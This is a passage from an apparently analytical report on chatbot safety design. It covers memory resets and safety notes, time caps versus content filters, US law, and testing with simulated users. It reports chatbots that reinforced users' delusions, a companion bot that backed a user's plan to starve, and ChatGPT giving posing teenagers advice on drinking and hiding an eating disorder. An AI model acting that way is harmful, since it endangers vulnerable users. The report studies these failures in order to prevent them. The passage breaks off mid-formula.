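The case for limiting memory to reduce attachment is weaker. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, which lasted a few weeks or less, memory had little or no effect on how attached or close people felt. A longer trial might find an effect.

A chatbot can also help people without remembering them. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to ordinary GPT-4, a version instructed to listen supportively, or a waiting list. Neither chatbot kept a memory of the conversation, partly to protect the women's privacy and partly to reduce the pressure of discussing sensitive subjects. Anxiety and depression scores fell significantly more with the supportive version than in the other two groups. The trial had no chatbot with memory for comparison, so it can't show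 whether memory would have increased the benefit or caused attachment.

Users' accounts suggest that memory matters to them, but they disagree on how much they want. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports that people valued continuity in some conversations and disliked it when a companion brought up something unwelcome from the past. It recommends deciding whether a companion should use a memory at all, and then when and how. For teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues advise operators to provide clear ways to delete memories and reset the relationship, and not to use memory to make the relationship seem exclusive.

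A forced reset can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts about Character.AI, describes users' intense grief after losing access to a chatbot. Clearing a conversation takes away less than deleting the character, but a user may feel a similar loss if the character no longer recognises them. A reset also may not end the attachment, since *How AI Companionship Develops* reports that people's experience of their own companion carried over to a generic chatbot.

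An operator has better grounds for resetting a conversation when it is escalating than when the user is attached to the chatbot. For attachment, the evidence favours changing how the chatbot interacts with the user, and memory limits can give users control over what it recalls.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A full reset removes warning signs, which is a serious drawback. Suppose a user writes about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and a week later, in a new conversation, asks how to find someone's home address. The second request looks ordinary without the first conversation. A reset within a single conversation has the same drawback for the two models that Nicholls and colleagues found became safer with a longer history.

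OpenAI addresses this with safety summaries, announced in May 2026, which are temporary notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT receives one only when it is relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries, for instance by withholding a dangerous detail or guiding the user towards support. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long it should remain relevant.

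OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The figures below are its reported improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

For harm to others, the gain was larger when the evidence was spread over several conversations, which is where a full reset would lose the most. But without starting rates, readers cannot tell how many dangerous cases ChatGPT still missed. OpenAI also introduced the summaries together with new training and did not report their effects separately. The gains within single conversations probably came more from the training than from the summaries, because the earlier messages were already in the context.

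In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later conversations. In ordinary chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, which suggests the summaries rarely interfere with everyday use.

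The summaries don't cover a user who is slowly becoming convinced of a delusion but shows no sign of immediate danger. In simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues, giving the chatbot a score for delusional language substantially weakened the escalation, which suggests that risk information could help these users too. But the score came from the user's latest message, so the study did not test whether a warning from an earlier conversation would work.

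### Separating relationship memory from safety memory

An operator can keep two separate memory stores, one to help the chatbot maintain a relationship with the user and one to help it recognise danger. The operator then doesn't have to choose between having the chatbot remember everything and having it forget everything.

| | Relationship memory | Safety memory |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Preferences, shared history, the character's past with the user | Warning signs, their dates and how the chatbot responded |
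| When the chatbot uses it | In ordinary conversation | Only when it bears on a serious risk |
| Who controls it | The user or a parent | The operator, within published limits |
| When it expires | When the user or parent deletes it | After a fixed period |
| Main danger | Agreement with old mistakes, and possibly closer attachment | False notes, and exposure of very private information |

With this arrangement, a reset during a troubled conversation could work as follows:

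1. The software tells the user, outside the character's voice, that the chat will start afresh.
2. A separate model writes a short safety note from the transcript.
3. The new context opens with the note, but without the transcript or any relationship memory drawn from it.
4. The user can still read the old thread but can't continue it.
5. The operator deletes the note when its time limit expires.

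The note's wording matters because "The user has discovered that the world is a simulation" would present the delusion to the new context as a fact. A better note would be "The user believes the world is a simulation and has stopped taking medication. The chatbot agreed with the belief." Bensal and colleagues' results support recording both sides of the conversation, because the most damaging memories kept the user's claim without the correction. None of these studies tested a reset combined with a safety note, so an operator would need to compare it with a plain reset and with continuing the conversation.

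The stores also have to stay separate in practice. If the companion character can use the safety note freely, it may mention a suicidal night during a cheerful conversation, or use it to suggest that nobody else understands the user. The note should change how carefully the model responds, but the character should not talk about it.

### The privacy cost

A safety note may record something very private. According to OpenAI's help pages, turning memory off does not disable the limited use of earlier conversations for safety, though a user might reasonably expect the chatbot to forget what they typed. Users who learn this, including some who most need help, may stop confiding in the chatbot. An operator should explain the exception next to the memory switch.

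Many notes would also concern people who are not in danger. In a hypothetical example, a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 are at serious risk. Its classifier detects 900 of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else, or 4,995 people. About 85% of the notes would describe someone who was not at serious risk. Making replies slightly more cautious for these people does little harm, but suspending their accounts or contacting the police could do a great deal of harm. Mehta and colleagues warn that their system for labelling delusional messages is not accurate enough for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement, and that others could use similar methods to exploit people when they are vulnerable.

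Operators can reduce the harm by deleting notes early, restricting which staff can see them, and forbidding the use of notes for advertising or engagement. They should also let users challenge a note that has affected how the service treats them. Deleting notes on schedule also keeps them from passing to a buyer if the company is later sold.

A technical approach could limit access further. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers that do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Software looks for patterns of risk across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a risk.

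That design is meant to keep business data private and detect misuse. A companion chatbot also needs a little information about the earlier danger to respond well. An operator could have software write and retrieve the note without giving staff access to it, but staff would then find it harder to correct mistakes.

Safety memory may not be legal everywhere. California's definition of persistent memory excludes information that an operator needs to keep a child safe, so a narrow safety note appears to be lawful there. New York's new law bars a chatbot from using a minor's health or personal information from any previous session. Read literally, the law would prevent a chatbot from using a note that a 15-year-old had described suicidal thoughts the night before. The rule also applies when the operator has not established that a user is an adult. Operators with users in New York should get legal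 advice before the law takes effect and offer human help during the session in which warning signs appear.

European Union data protection law treats health information as a special category that companies may process only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis for keeping a note that the user hasn't agreed to and can't switch off, so an operator would need to establish another ground first.

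## Choosing between format limits and content filters

A content filter can stop a dangerous reply in the first minute of a conversation, before a format limit such as a time cap takes effect. A filter that reads one message at a time would allow a series of replies that each look harmless, but a format limit can interrupt the series. Most products need both, so the operator has to decide which control to rely on for each harm.

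| | Format limit | Filter that reads one message at a time |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must detect | Time, turns or settings, and often the user's age | Danger in the wording of a message |
| Harms it can reduce | Lost time and sleep, very long conversations, attachment to a persona | Dangerous instructions, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm |
| Harms it misses | A dangerous reply before the limit applies | Slow escalation, dependence, a warning the chatbot should have given |
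| Who bears the errors | Heavy users, including pupils and people in crisis | People with good reasons to discuss sensitive subjects, and anyone who receives a harmful reply that the filter missed |
| Cost to ordinary users | None below a time limit, but persona and memory limits affect everyone | Occasional refusals at any point |
| Checking compliance | Logs and settings | A sample of transcripts, and people to judge them |
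| Ways round it | Another account, product or device | Rewording the request, or presenting it as fiction or homework |

Persona limits are mostly mixed rules, so they belong partly in both columns.

A cap's errors predictably affect heavy users, while a filter can wrongly refuse anyone at any time. A filter can also miss harmful content, which can leave parents trusting a safeguard that doesn't work. Fortune (2026) describes 2025 tests in which ChatGPT told researchers posing as 13-year-olds how to get drunk and how to conceal an eating disorder, answers that a one-hour cap would not have changed.

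Rewording a request takes seconds and works within the same account, while opening a second account to escape a cap takes more effort.

### Filters that read whole conversations

Some filters now judge a conversation as a whole, which weakens the usual argument for format limits. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the harm that single-message filters miss by three conditions: the conversation breaks a policy overall, every turn scores as low-risk on its own, and a score that includes the earlier turns crosses a danger threshold. The paper's filter tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information has accumulated and whether the chatbot's refusals are weakening.

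The test used artificial conversations of eight user turns, with each harmful type matched to harmless conversations of the same length. Matching the lengths matters because in an older test set, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had only one, so a program that just counted turns could get a perfect score without detecting any harm.

Mishra and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a filter gives a random harmful conversation a higher risk score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Two existing filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored about 1 on the artificial conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695. The researchers' own filter scored 0.919. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter that does very well on artificial conversations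 will work on its users' conversations.

Even the good results may not carry over to companion chatbots. The human-written conversations had only three user turns each. The harmful ones came from people testing safeguards and the harmless ones from ordinary chats, so a filter could improve its score by recognizing which source a conversation came from. The tests also covered people seeking forbidden material, whereas someone developing a delusion may never ask for any.

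An invented example shows what an operator would need to know. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day, and 200 of them slowly become harmful. Sixty of those 200 last more than an hour, and so do 3,000 harmless ones. The whole-conversation filter detects 80% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Control | Harmful conversations interrupted | Harmless conversations interrupted |
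|---|---|---|
| One-hour session cap | 60 | 3,000 |
| Whole-conversation filter | 160 | 998 |

The filter does better on both counts, and it can act before the hour is up. It would have to wrongly flag about 3% of harmless conversations to interrupt as many as the cap does. An operator with a filter this good should prefer it to a session cap for controlling escalation. Until an operator has measured its filter's errors on its own conversations, it has no basis for that choice, and a cap is a reasonable safeguard.

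Dependence is harder for filters to detect because it can develop over months of conversations that are each harmless, even when read in full. To detect it from the text, an operator would have to keep and analyse a user's private conversations for all those months. The operator could count visits or hours without storing or analysing the conversations, but these counts can't show that the user is dependent.

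The two methods also work together. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a high score could trigger a warning, a delay or a stricter policy.

### The case for format rules

A rule about time is easier to state than a rule about content. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation", and whether one about a violent historical event is a violent conversation. Ambrose also thinks users would disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ambrose uses these examples to argue against content rules, and opposes legal time limits too, but the examples are also a good reason to choose a time limit over a content rule wherever a time limit would be enough.

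*AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends that lawmakers target design features instead of content. It suggests possible exemptions for chatbots that nobody can use for more than three hours continuously, or that cannot resume earlier conversations with retained memory. An inspector could check either condition without reading any messages. Checking some of its other "design features", such as limited sycophancy and no emulated empathy, would still require reading the replies. The commission also acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, so it bases its case partly on the risk of waiting.

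Some format rules are unclear. FIRE, an American free-speech group, objects that California's SB 243 restricts "rewarding" chat features without defining them. Even when a rule is clear, companies can argue over which products it covers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

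Even a rule that is easy to audit does no good if nobody audits it. The Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 either didn't work as described or were difficult to use, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

### How ChatGPT for Teens combines the two

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that the company released on 18 August for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI gives people this version if they state an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

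The format limits include break reminders and Quiet Hours, which parents can set if they have linked their account to the teenager's. Teenagers or parents can also choose Study Hours, when the chatbot starts in a mode where it asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Content safeguards cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual material.

Other features mix format limits and content filters. When the software classifies a teenager as trying to shortcut an assignment, it can redirect them to the guided mode. The persona rules forbid romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. The announcement mentions no default session or daily cap.

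Child-safety experts told Engadget that the product needed independent testing. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that OpenAI had not published error rates for its age estimates, and he expected teenagers to look for ways around the estimates. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said OpenAI's existing content restrictions "don't work or erode over time" and that the company had offered no way to hold it accountable. Meetali Jain likewise says that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if it polices itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

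A control that depends on content can fail at several steps. For a safety alert to reach a parent, the parent must have linked an account, a classifier must flag the conversation, and an employee must review it. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour of the message. When Common Sense Media tested an earlier version in November 2025 with explicit messages about suicide, alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours, and some never came. Torney accepted that the system might have improved since.

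Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the research on Tessa, supported the new alerts about eating disorders because involving the family is among the most effective treatments for adolescents. She acknowledged that some parents contribute to the problem. Golin wanted OpenAI to try the alerts with a smaller group first to see whether they leave teenagers better off.

OpenAI has published tests of how its models handle sensitive conversations with under-18s, and says it will keep testing the protections with experts and families. The tests cover content such as self-harm and violence, but they don't show whether break reminders or Quiet Hours change how teenagers use the product.

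### Objections to format limits

Ambrose calls government-set time caps "a blunt mandate" that undermines parents, since what harms one child may help another, and prefers controls that parents set themselves. Supporters argue, in the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the CHATBOT Act, that prolonged conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift" and that time and memory limits can reduce it without affecting how the chatbot functions. That is too optimistic, because a memory limit makes the chatbot less useful to a pupil who wants to continue yesterday's project, and only some models become less safe as a conversation grows.

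A better answer, from Golin, is that most parents never use optional controls. A default limit protects children whose parents do nothing, and other parents can change it. Golin's proposal therefore keeps the parental choice Ambrose wants but starts from the safer setting.

Caps also interrupt harmless conversations. In the example above, the session cap interrupts 50 of them for every harmful one. An operator can reduce this disruption by letting people save their work and by exempting a structured mode, such as a set of maths exercises, which it can identify from the product's settings. Neither measure helps someone who needs a long, open-ended conversation immediately.

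Another objection is that a time cap reduces exposure to an addictive design without changing it. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) describes three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design and the disruption of children's social skills. It finds that most legislation deals only with the first. The objection is sound against a cap used alone, but weaker against limits on persona and notifications, which do change the design.

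Rules that apply only to minors require some way of estimating age. Ambrose says OpenAI estimates it from signals such as how long an account has existed and when the user is active, and asks adults it has misjudged to verify their age with a selfie. Ambrose also cites a figure from Yoti, an age-estimation company, of a 99.3% success rate for 13-to-17-year-olds, but this doesn't measure how many adults a system would wrongly treat as minors.

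Age-specific content filters need the same age checks as age-specific format limits, so the need for checks is no reason to prefer filters. An operator can avoid the checks by using limits that suit everyone, such as an easy exit and a break reminder. Ambrose instead proposes an optional "child flag" that parents switch on once in a device's settings and apps can detect without collecting more personal information. It would spare most adults an age check, but it would miss children whose parents never set it.

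Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, a post for the digital-rights group EFF, objects to the bill mainly on privacy grounds. The bill would make companies offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations and tools for analysing them. Mullin warns that such records would attract hackers and litigants, and that the bill would put pressure on companies to check ages even though its text says this isn't required. Mullin also objects to building the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. The danger from stored records is a strong reason to drop the monitoring, but it hardly applies to the time limits, which an operator can enforce without keeping any transcript. The bill's supporters could therefore keep the time limits and drop the monitoring.

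Strict limits may also push people towards less careful products. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a growing ecosystem of pornographic chatbots outside the well-funded companies. A teenager who leaves a mainstream chatbot because of a cap could end up using one of these, as could one who leaves because a filter refused a request. This risk is a reason to avoid limits stricter than the evidence supports and to enforce the same rules against small operators.

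Some critics expect better models to make such rules unnecessary. *False GUARD*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites KORA, a child-safety benchmark on which OpenAI's models rose from 37% for GPT-4o to 71% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This is substantial progress in handling conversations that may be inappropriate for minors, but a model could handle every such conversation well and still keep a child up until three in the morning.

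### Why American law may treat them differently

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, so an operator may set its own time cap even if courts strike down laws that require one. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia set out two tests for laws that restrict speech. A law that singles out speech by its message or subject faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. A neutral rule on the time, place or manner of speech faces intermediate scrutiny and must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

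In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) applies these tests to chatbots and expects courts to strike down most rules on what a chatbot may say, including bans on messages that promote self-harm or anorexia. Lyons gives well-designed neutral rules a meaningful chance of surviving. A time cap on every chatbot, regardless of subject, would seem neutral. A ban on a chatbot claiming to have feelings is more vulnerable to challenge because it restricts what the chatbot says.

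A court can still block a time limit if the law's exemptions depend on content. Virginia limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit, and in February 2026 the court temporarily blocked the law. The limit applied regardless of what a child viewed on a covered service, but the law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or online shopping, so officials would have had to examine subject matter to decide which services it covered. A child could have watched a long religious programme on a streaming service but not an equally long church service on YouTube.

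The judge added that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny because it covered too much speech and made adults prove their age. The court also said that a state may enforce a limit that a parent has chosen but may not impose one that parents must lift. California's chatbot caps and the default that Golin recommends are both limits that parents must lift. An operator can adopt such a default voluntarily, but a state that requires one should expect a similar challenge.

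The ruling does not bind courts in California, and Virginia appealed in March, according to NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case. The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), which concerned an Ohio law requiring parental consent for social media. internetcases, a legal blog, reports that the court considered the law content-based but narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. One of the three judges agreed only with the outcome and another dissented, so the reasoning is an uncertain guide to later cases.

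Courts also haven't decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. *The Listener’s First Amendment* recounts a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide in which a judge was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' speech rights. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without resolving the question.

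### A homework assistant for 14-year-olds

A single reply can seriously harm a 14-year-old, so this product should rely mainly on content filters. At least one filter should check the whole conversation, in case the pupil drifts off the subject. The assistant should start in a guided mode during homework hours, as OpenAI's Study Hours allow, to discourage copying. Only a parent or teacher should be able to change those hours.

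A one-hour session cap is a poor fit because a pupil with an exam the next day may need three hours. A night limit that a parent can change would protect sleep with less disruption to schoolwork. The assistant should have a plain persona, send no notifications to draw the pupil back, and remember progress in each subject but nothing personal. These restrictions may also keep it outside California's definition of a companion chatbot, and therefore outside that state's caps, though the operator would need legal advice.

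A school that supplies the accounts already knows its pupils' ages, so the operator can avoid scanning faces or guessing ages. If timestamps show that many pupils use the assistant for hours outside homework time, the operator should add a daily cap on use.

### An adult companion app

The main dangers here are attachment and escalation, and both can build through messages that look harmless. The operator should limit the chatbot's persona first, because the trial evidence for doing so is stronger than the evidence for limiting time or memory.

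JCOTS recommends a default version with limited sycophancy and no romantic or sexual conversation, which adults could change through an account. It also recommends break reminders every two hours, usage summaries and an easy way to exit for all users. Most of this suits a companion app. The commission suggests that the default version avoid personal pronouns, but this goes further than the evidence supports, since a very cold chatbot left more people feeling worse in Kirk and colleagues' trial. By default, the chatbot should instead be courteous without claiming to love or need the user.

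The people most likely to switch on the intimate version may be those most at risk of dependence. Every version should therefore have a filter that scans whole conversations for delusions and suicidal thoughts. If the filter flags something serious, the chatbot should start a fresh context with a safety note. The operator should check the filter's false alarms before letting it interrupt conversations automatically.

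A compulsory daily cap is hard to justify for adults because no trial has tested one yet. The app should instead let users set their own cap and make them wait a day before raising it, so they can't override it on impulse.

### A mental-health support bot

A hard stop during a crisis could do the most damage in a mental-health chatbot, so detecting danger and connecting the person with human help should take priority over any time limit. Ambrose recommends Utah's HB 452 as a model. It requires that licensed therapists help develop and review mental-health chatbots, and that testing ensure the output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Clinicians have to read the replies to check that standard, because timing the conversations would not show whether a chatbot meets it.

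A structured format can still make the bot safer. Exercises written by clinicians have a natural end, which keeps most sessions short without a timer. The software can also block any message in these exercises that staff have not approved. The bot should not play a friend or partner, claim to hold a licence, or send messages designed to bring the user back. If the bot also allows free typing, a filter should check the whole conversation, and the button for human help should stay on every screen.

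Too many restrictions would send people elsewhere. Ambrose cites a 2025 Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, so many of them already have a general-purpose alternative. The operator should keep the bot available at night, when other help is scarce, and test how long a handover to a trained person takes then. If no one can answer within minutes, the operator should state this on the opening screen and list a crisis line that can answer that quickly.

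## Testing a format limit before release

An operator can find many of the faults in a format limit before release by having a language model play the user. This puts nobody at risk, and the operator can run the same conversation with and without the limit, which is impossible with a person. Researchers have built several such tests, mostly to compare one chatbot with another. To test a format limit, the operator has to keep the chatbot the same and change the format.

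### Planning the test

1. **State the harm and how the limit should reduce it.** "Resets make the chatbot safer" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that clearing the context every 20 messages will lower the share of replies that endorse a delusion, because the chatbot can no longer build on its own earlier endorsements. Decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the limit.
2. **Write the simulated users.** Give each one a background, a goal and a way of writing. Include ordinary users, such as a pupil revising for an exam, because they will bear the limit's costs.
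3. **Hold the model fixed.** Use the same model version, system prompt and settings throughout, and run every format within a few days, because companies sometimes change a model without announcing it.
4. **Vary only the format.** If a new mode also brings a new persona, the test can't show which of them made the difference.
5. **Score whole conversations.** A series of replies can be harmful even if each one looks harmless.
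6. **Check the scores against human raters** who don't know which format produced each conversation.

### The same 200 messages in three formats

Suppose an operator is considering resetting the conversation after every 20 messages and hasn't decided whether to keep persistent memory on. It writes 200 messages from a fictional user who gradually comes to believe something false, then sends them to the chatbot in three formats.

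| Format | What the chatbot can use when it answers message 150 |
|---|---|
| One conversation | The previous 149 messages and its replies, if they fit in the context window |
| Ten conversations of 20 messages, with memory | Nine messages and replies, plus whatever the memory system kept from the seven earlier conversations |
| Ten conversations of 20 messages, without memory | Nine messages and replies |

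The difference between the single conversation and the ten conversations without memory is the full effect of resetting. Comparing the two sets of ten isolates the effect of memory. Comparing the single conversation with the ten that have memory shows what changes when the software replaces a full transcript with a selection from it. The first 20 messages are a check on the test, because no reset has happened yet, so the replies should differ only by chance.

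Suppose the chatbot endorses the delusion in 30% of its later replies in the single conversation, 22% with resets and memory, and 12% with resets alone. Resets alone lower the rate by 18 percentage points, and memory adds back 10. Before considering shorter conversations, this operator should change what its memory system stores.

A message like "go on" makes sense in the single conversation but not at the start of a fresh one, so every block of 20 in the script should open with a message that can stand alone, worded identically in all three formats. The chatbot's own replies must also stay in the context until a reset, since they had the most lasting influence in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed.

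A second script can test whether length alone makes the chatbot's answers worse, which *DelusionEval* left open. It has 180 ordinary messages followed by the last 20 troubled ones from the first script. If the chatbot answers those 20 as badly as it did after 180 troubled messages, length is the likely cause. If it answers them as well as in a fresh conversation, the content of the earlier messages is the more likely cause, and a filter that checks the whole conversation may work better than a cap.

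The test could also show that a reset makes the chatbot less safe. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user developing psychosis. Six of the models first treated the user's experiences as a possible clinical problem between messages 21 and 26. A reset after message 20 would have erased the history just before they did so. But the messages were also becoming more alarming, so the models may have reacted to the latest message rather than the history. Running the script with and without resets would show whether the history mattered.

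### Fixed messages and users who react

A fixed script sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues also fixed the chatbot's side of the history. They scored each new reply and then discarded it, so the next test message followed the original chatbot's reply. This gives a clean comparison at each point, but a model's good or bad reply can't affect what comes later. The 200-message design keeps the chatbot's replies in the history, but the user's messages still don't respond to them. If the chatbot talks the user out of the delusion at message 40, the user still sounds delusional at message 41.

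A simulated user who reacts to the chatbot can be persuaded, encouraged or put off, so the test includes how each side influences the other. But the conversations diverge. By message 100, one user may be discussing medication and another planning dinner, so the operator needs many more conversations to separate the effect of the format from chance. An operator should start with fixed messages, which need fewer conversations and are easier to interpret, to see whether the format changes the chatbot's replies, and then use reacting users to see whether it changes the course of the conversation.

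MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes simulated users that raise certain points at set turns and respond freely in between. These fixed points reduced disagreement between repeated runs about which objectives a conversation had covered, from 18.9% to 6.1%. An operator testing a reset could fix the simulated user's messages just before and after it and let the user respond freely everywhere else.

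Another approach is to change one reply in a copy of a conversation, then continue both versions. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking reassurance, to make 30 simulated users. They ran each user three times with nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour generally increased as the conversations went on. The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one in one copy and continued both copies. The chatbot's replies remained less concerning in the edited copy for the five further turns they tested.

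An operator can test a format limit the same way, by continuing one copy of a conversation and resetting the other. The operator should run both to the same length. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users could stop once the chatbot had failed. That works for finding failures but not for testing the effect of conversation length, because the longest conversations will tend to be those that went well.

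### What the existing tests can measure

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts for *INTIMA*, covering 31 behaviours they had found in Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They sent each prompt to four models and used a fifth, Qwen-3, to classify whether the replies encouraged companionship or maintained boundaries. All four models encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. Each test is a single message and reply, so *INTIMA* can't test a session cap or a reset. An operator can use it as a quick first test of a persona limit by sending the same prompts with the old and new personas and comparing the replies.

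Spiral-Bench, created by the researcher Sam Paech, tests models over whole conversations. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns, in which the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". GPT-5 grades each reply for behaviours such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. At the benchmark's launch in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Twenty turns is too short to test most session caps, but an operator could extend the conversations and add resets.

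For companion products, the closest example is the test in Juneja and Lomidze's *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or, in one case, an "incel" identity (an incel here is a man who blames women for his lack of a partner). A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions of these users. A second AI model checked every message the simulated users wrote before it was sent, and returned it for rewriting if it didn't fit the character or the scenario.

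The simulated users talked to Replika through its ordinary website. They spent 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, then went through risky scenarios of about 15 turns each. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. When the test was repeated on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful. Most of the harmful replies were sympathetic. For example, when a user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support the plan.

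Every Replika account was in boyfriend or girlfriend mode, so these results don't show whether friend mode would have been safer. An operator could find out by testing both modes with the same users and scenarios.

### Testing the app as well as the model

Most researchers test chatbots through a developer interface, which lets a program send messages straight to the model. This method is fast and cheap, but it can leave out the app's timer, memory, filters and closing screen, which a test of a format limit has to include.

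*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbot behaviour differs between the ChatGPT app and the developer interface. The study ran 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench as 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both settings, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into the app by hand, and two of them graded each reply for four good and four bad behaviours.

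GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved slightly worse in the app. An operator therefore can't correct for the interface by assuming that the app is always safer. OpenAI had described the developer versions as matching the models in the app.

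The developer version of GPT-5 had also changed. In the original Spiral-Bench run in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, under the same model name, it showed about ten times as much good behaviour as bad. An operator should repeat its tests whenever the model changes, and on a schedule in case nobody announces a change.

In the app, the two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and GPT-5 near the end of the 20 turns. A ten-turn cap would therefore have cut off many of GPT-5's suggestions. An average over the whole conversation would not have shown this difference, so the operator should also record when each behaviour occurs.

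These conversations used ChatGPT's temporary chat, which kept them from affecting one another but left the effect of memory untested. To test memory, an operator should give each simulated user a fresh account and leave memory on.

### Scoring the conversations

The operator should give each simulated user one overall result per format, covering all 200 messages, and keep the scores for individual replies to locate problems. When testing a cap, it should compare harm per user, because a cap can reduce the number of harmful replies just by reducing the number of replies.

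A language model can do most of the scoring, but its agreement with human raters should be compared with how well the raters agree with each other. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate excerpts, the automated judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.49, while the clinicians' ratings correlated with each other's at only 0.41. The judge was about as consistent with a clinician as another clinician would be, but neither figure shows that the ratings are correct. If raters disagree this much, the operator should define the behaviour more narrowly and train the raters on examples before relying on their scores or the model's.

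Accuracy can be misleading when harm is uncommon. Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 of GPT-5's harm labels by hand and found 86.8% correct. But GPT-5 had labelled only 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. If the checked sample was similar, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have been correct about 85% of the time. Instead of accuracy, an operator should report the share of harmful conversations that the judge flagged and the share of flagged conversations that were harmful.

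### How many conversations are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 300 independent conversations produce no failures is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.00994, so after 300 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations approximates this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

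If 0.2% of a service's 100,000 daily conversations went wrong, there would be 200 failures a day. A test of 300 similar conversations would still have a 55% chance of finding none. Test conversations are usually harder than ordinary ones, and MIT Media Lab warns that its scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in everyday use. The 1% limit on the failure rate therefore applies only to conversations like those in the test.

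The 300 must also be separate conversations. Replies within one conversation share a user, a subject and a history, so one failure makes others more likely. A rough correction is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

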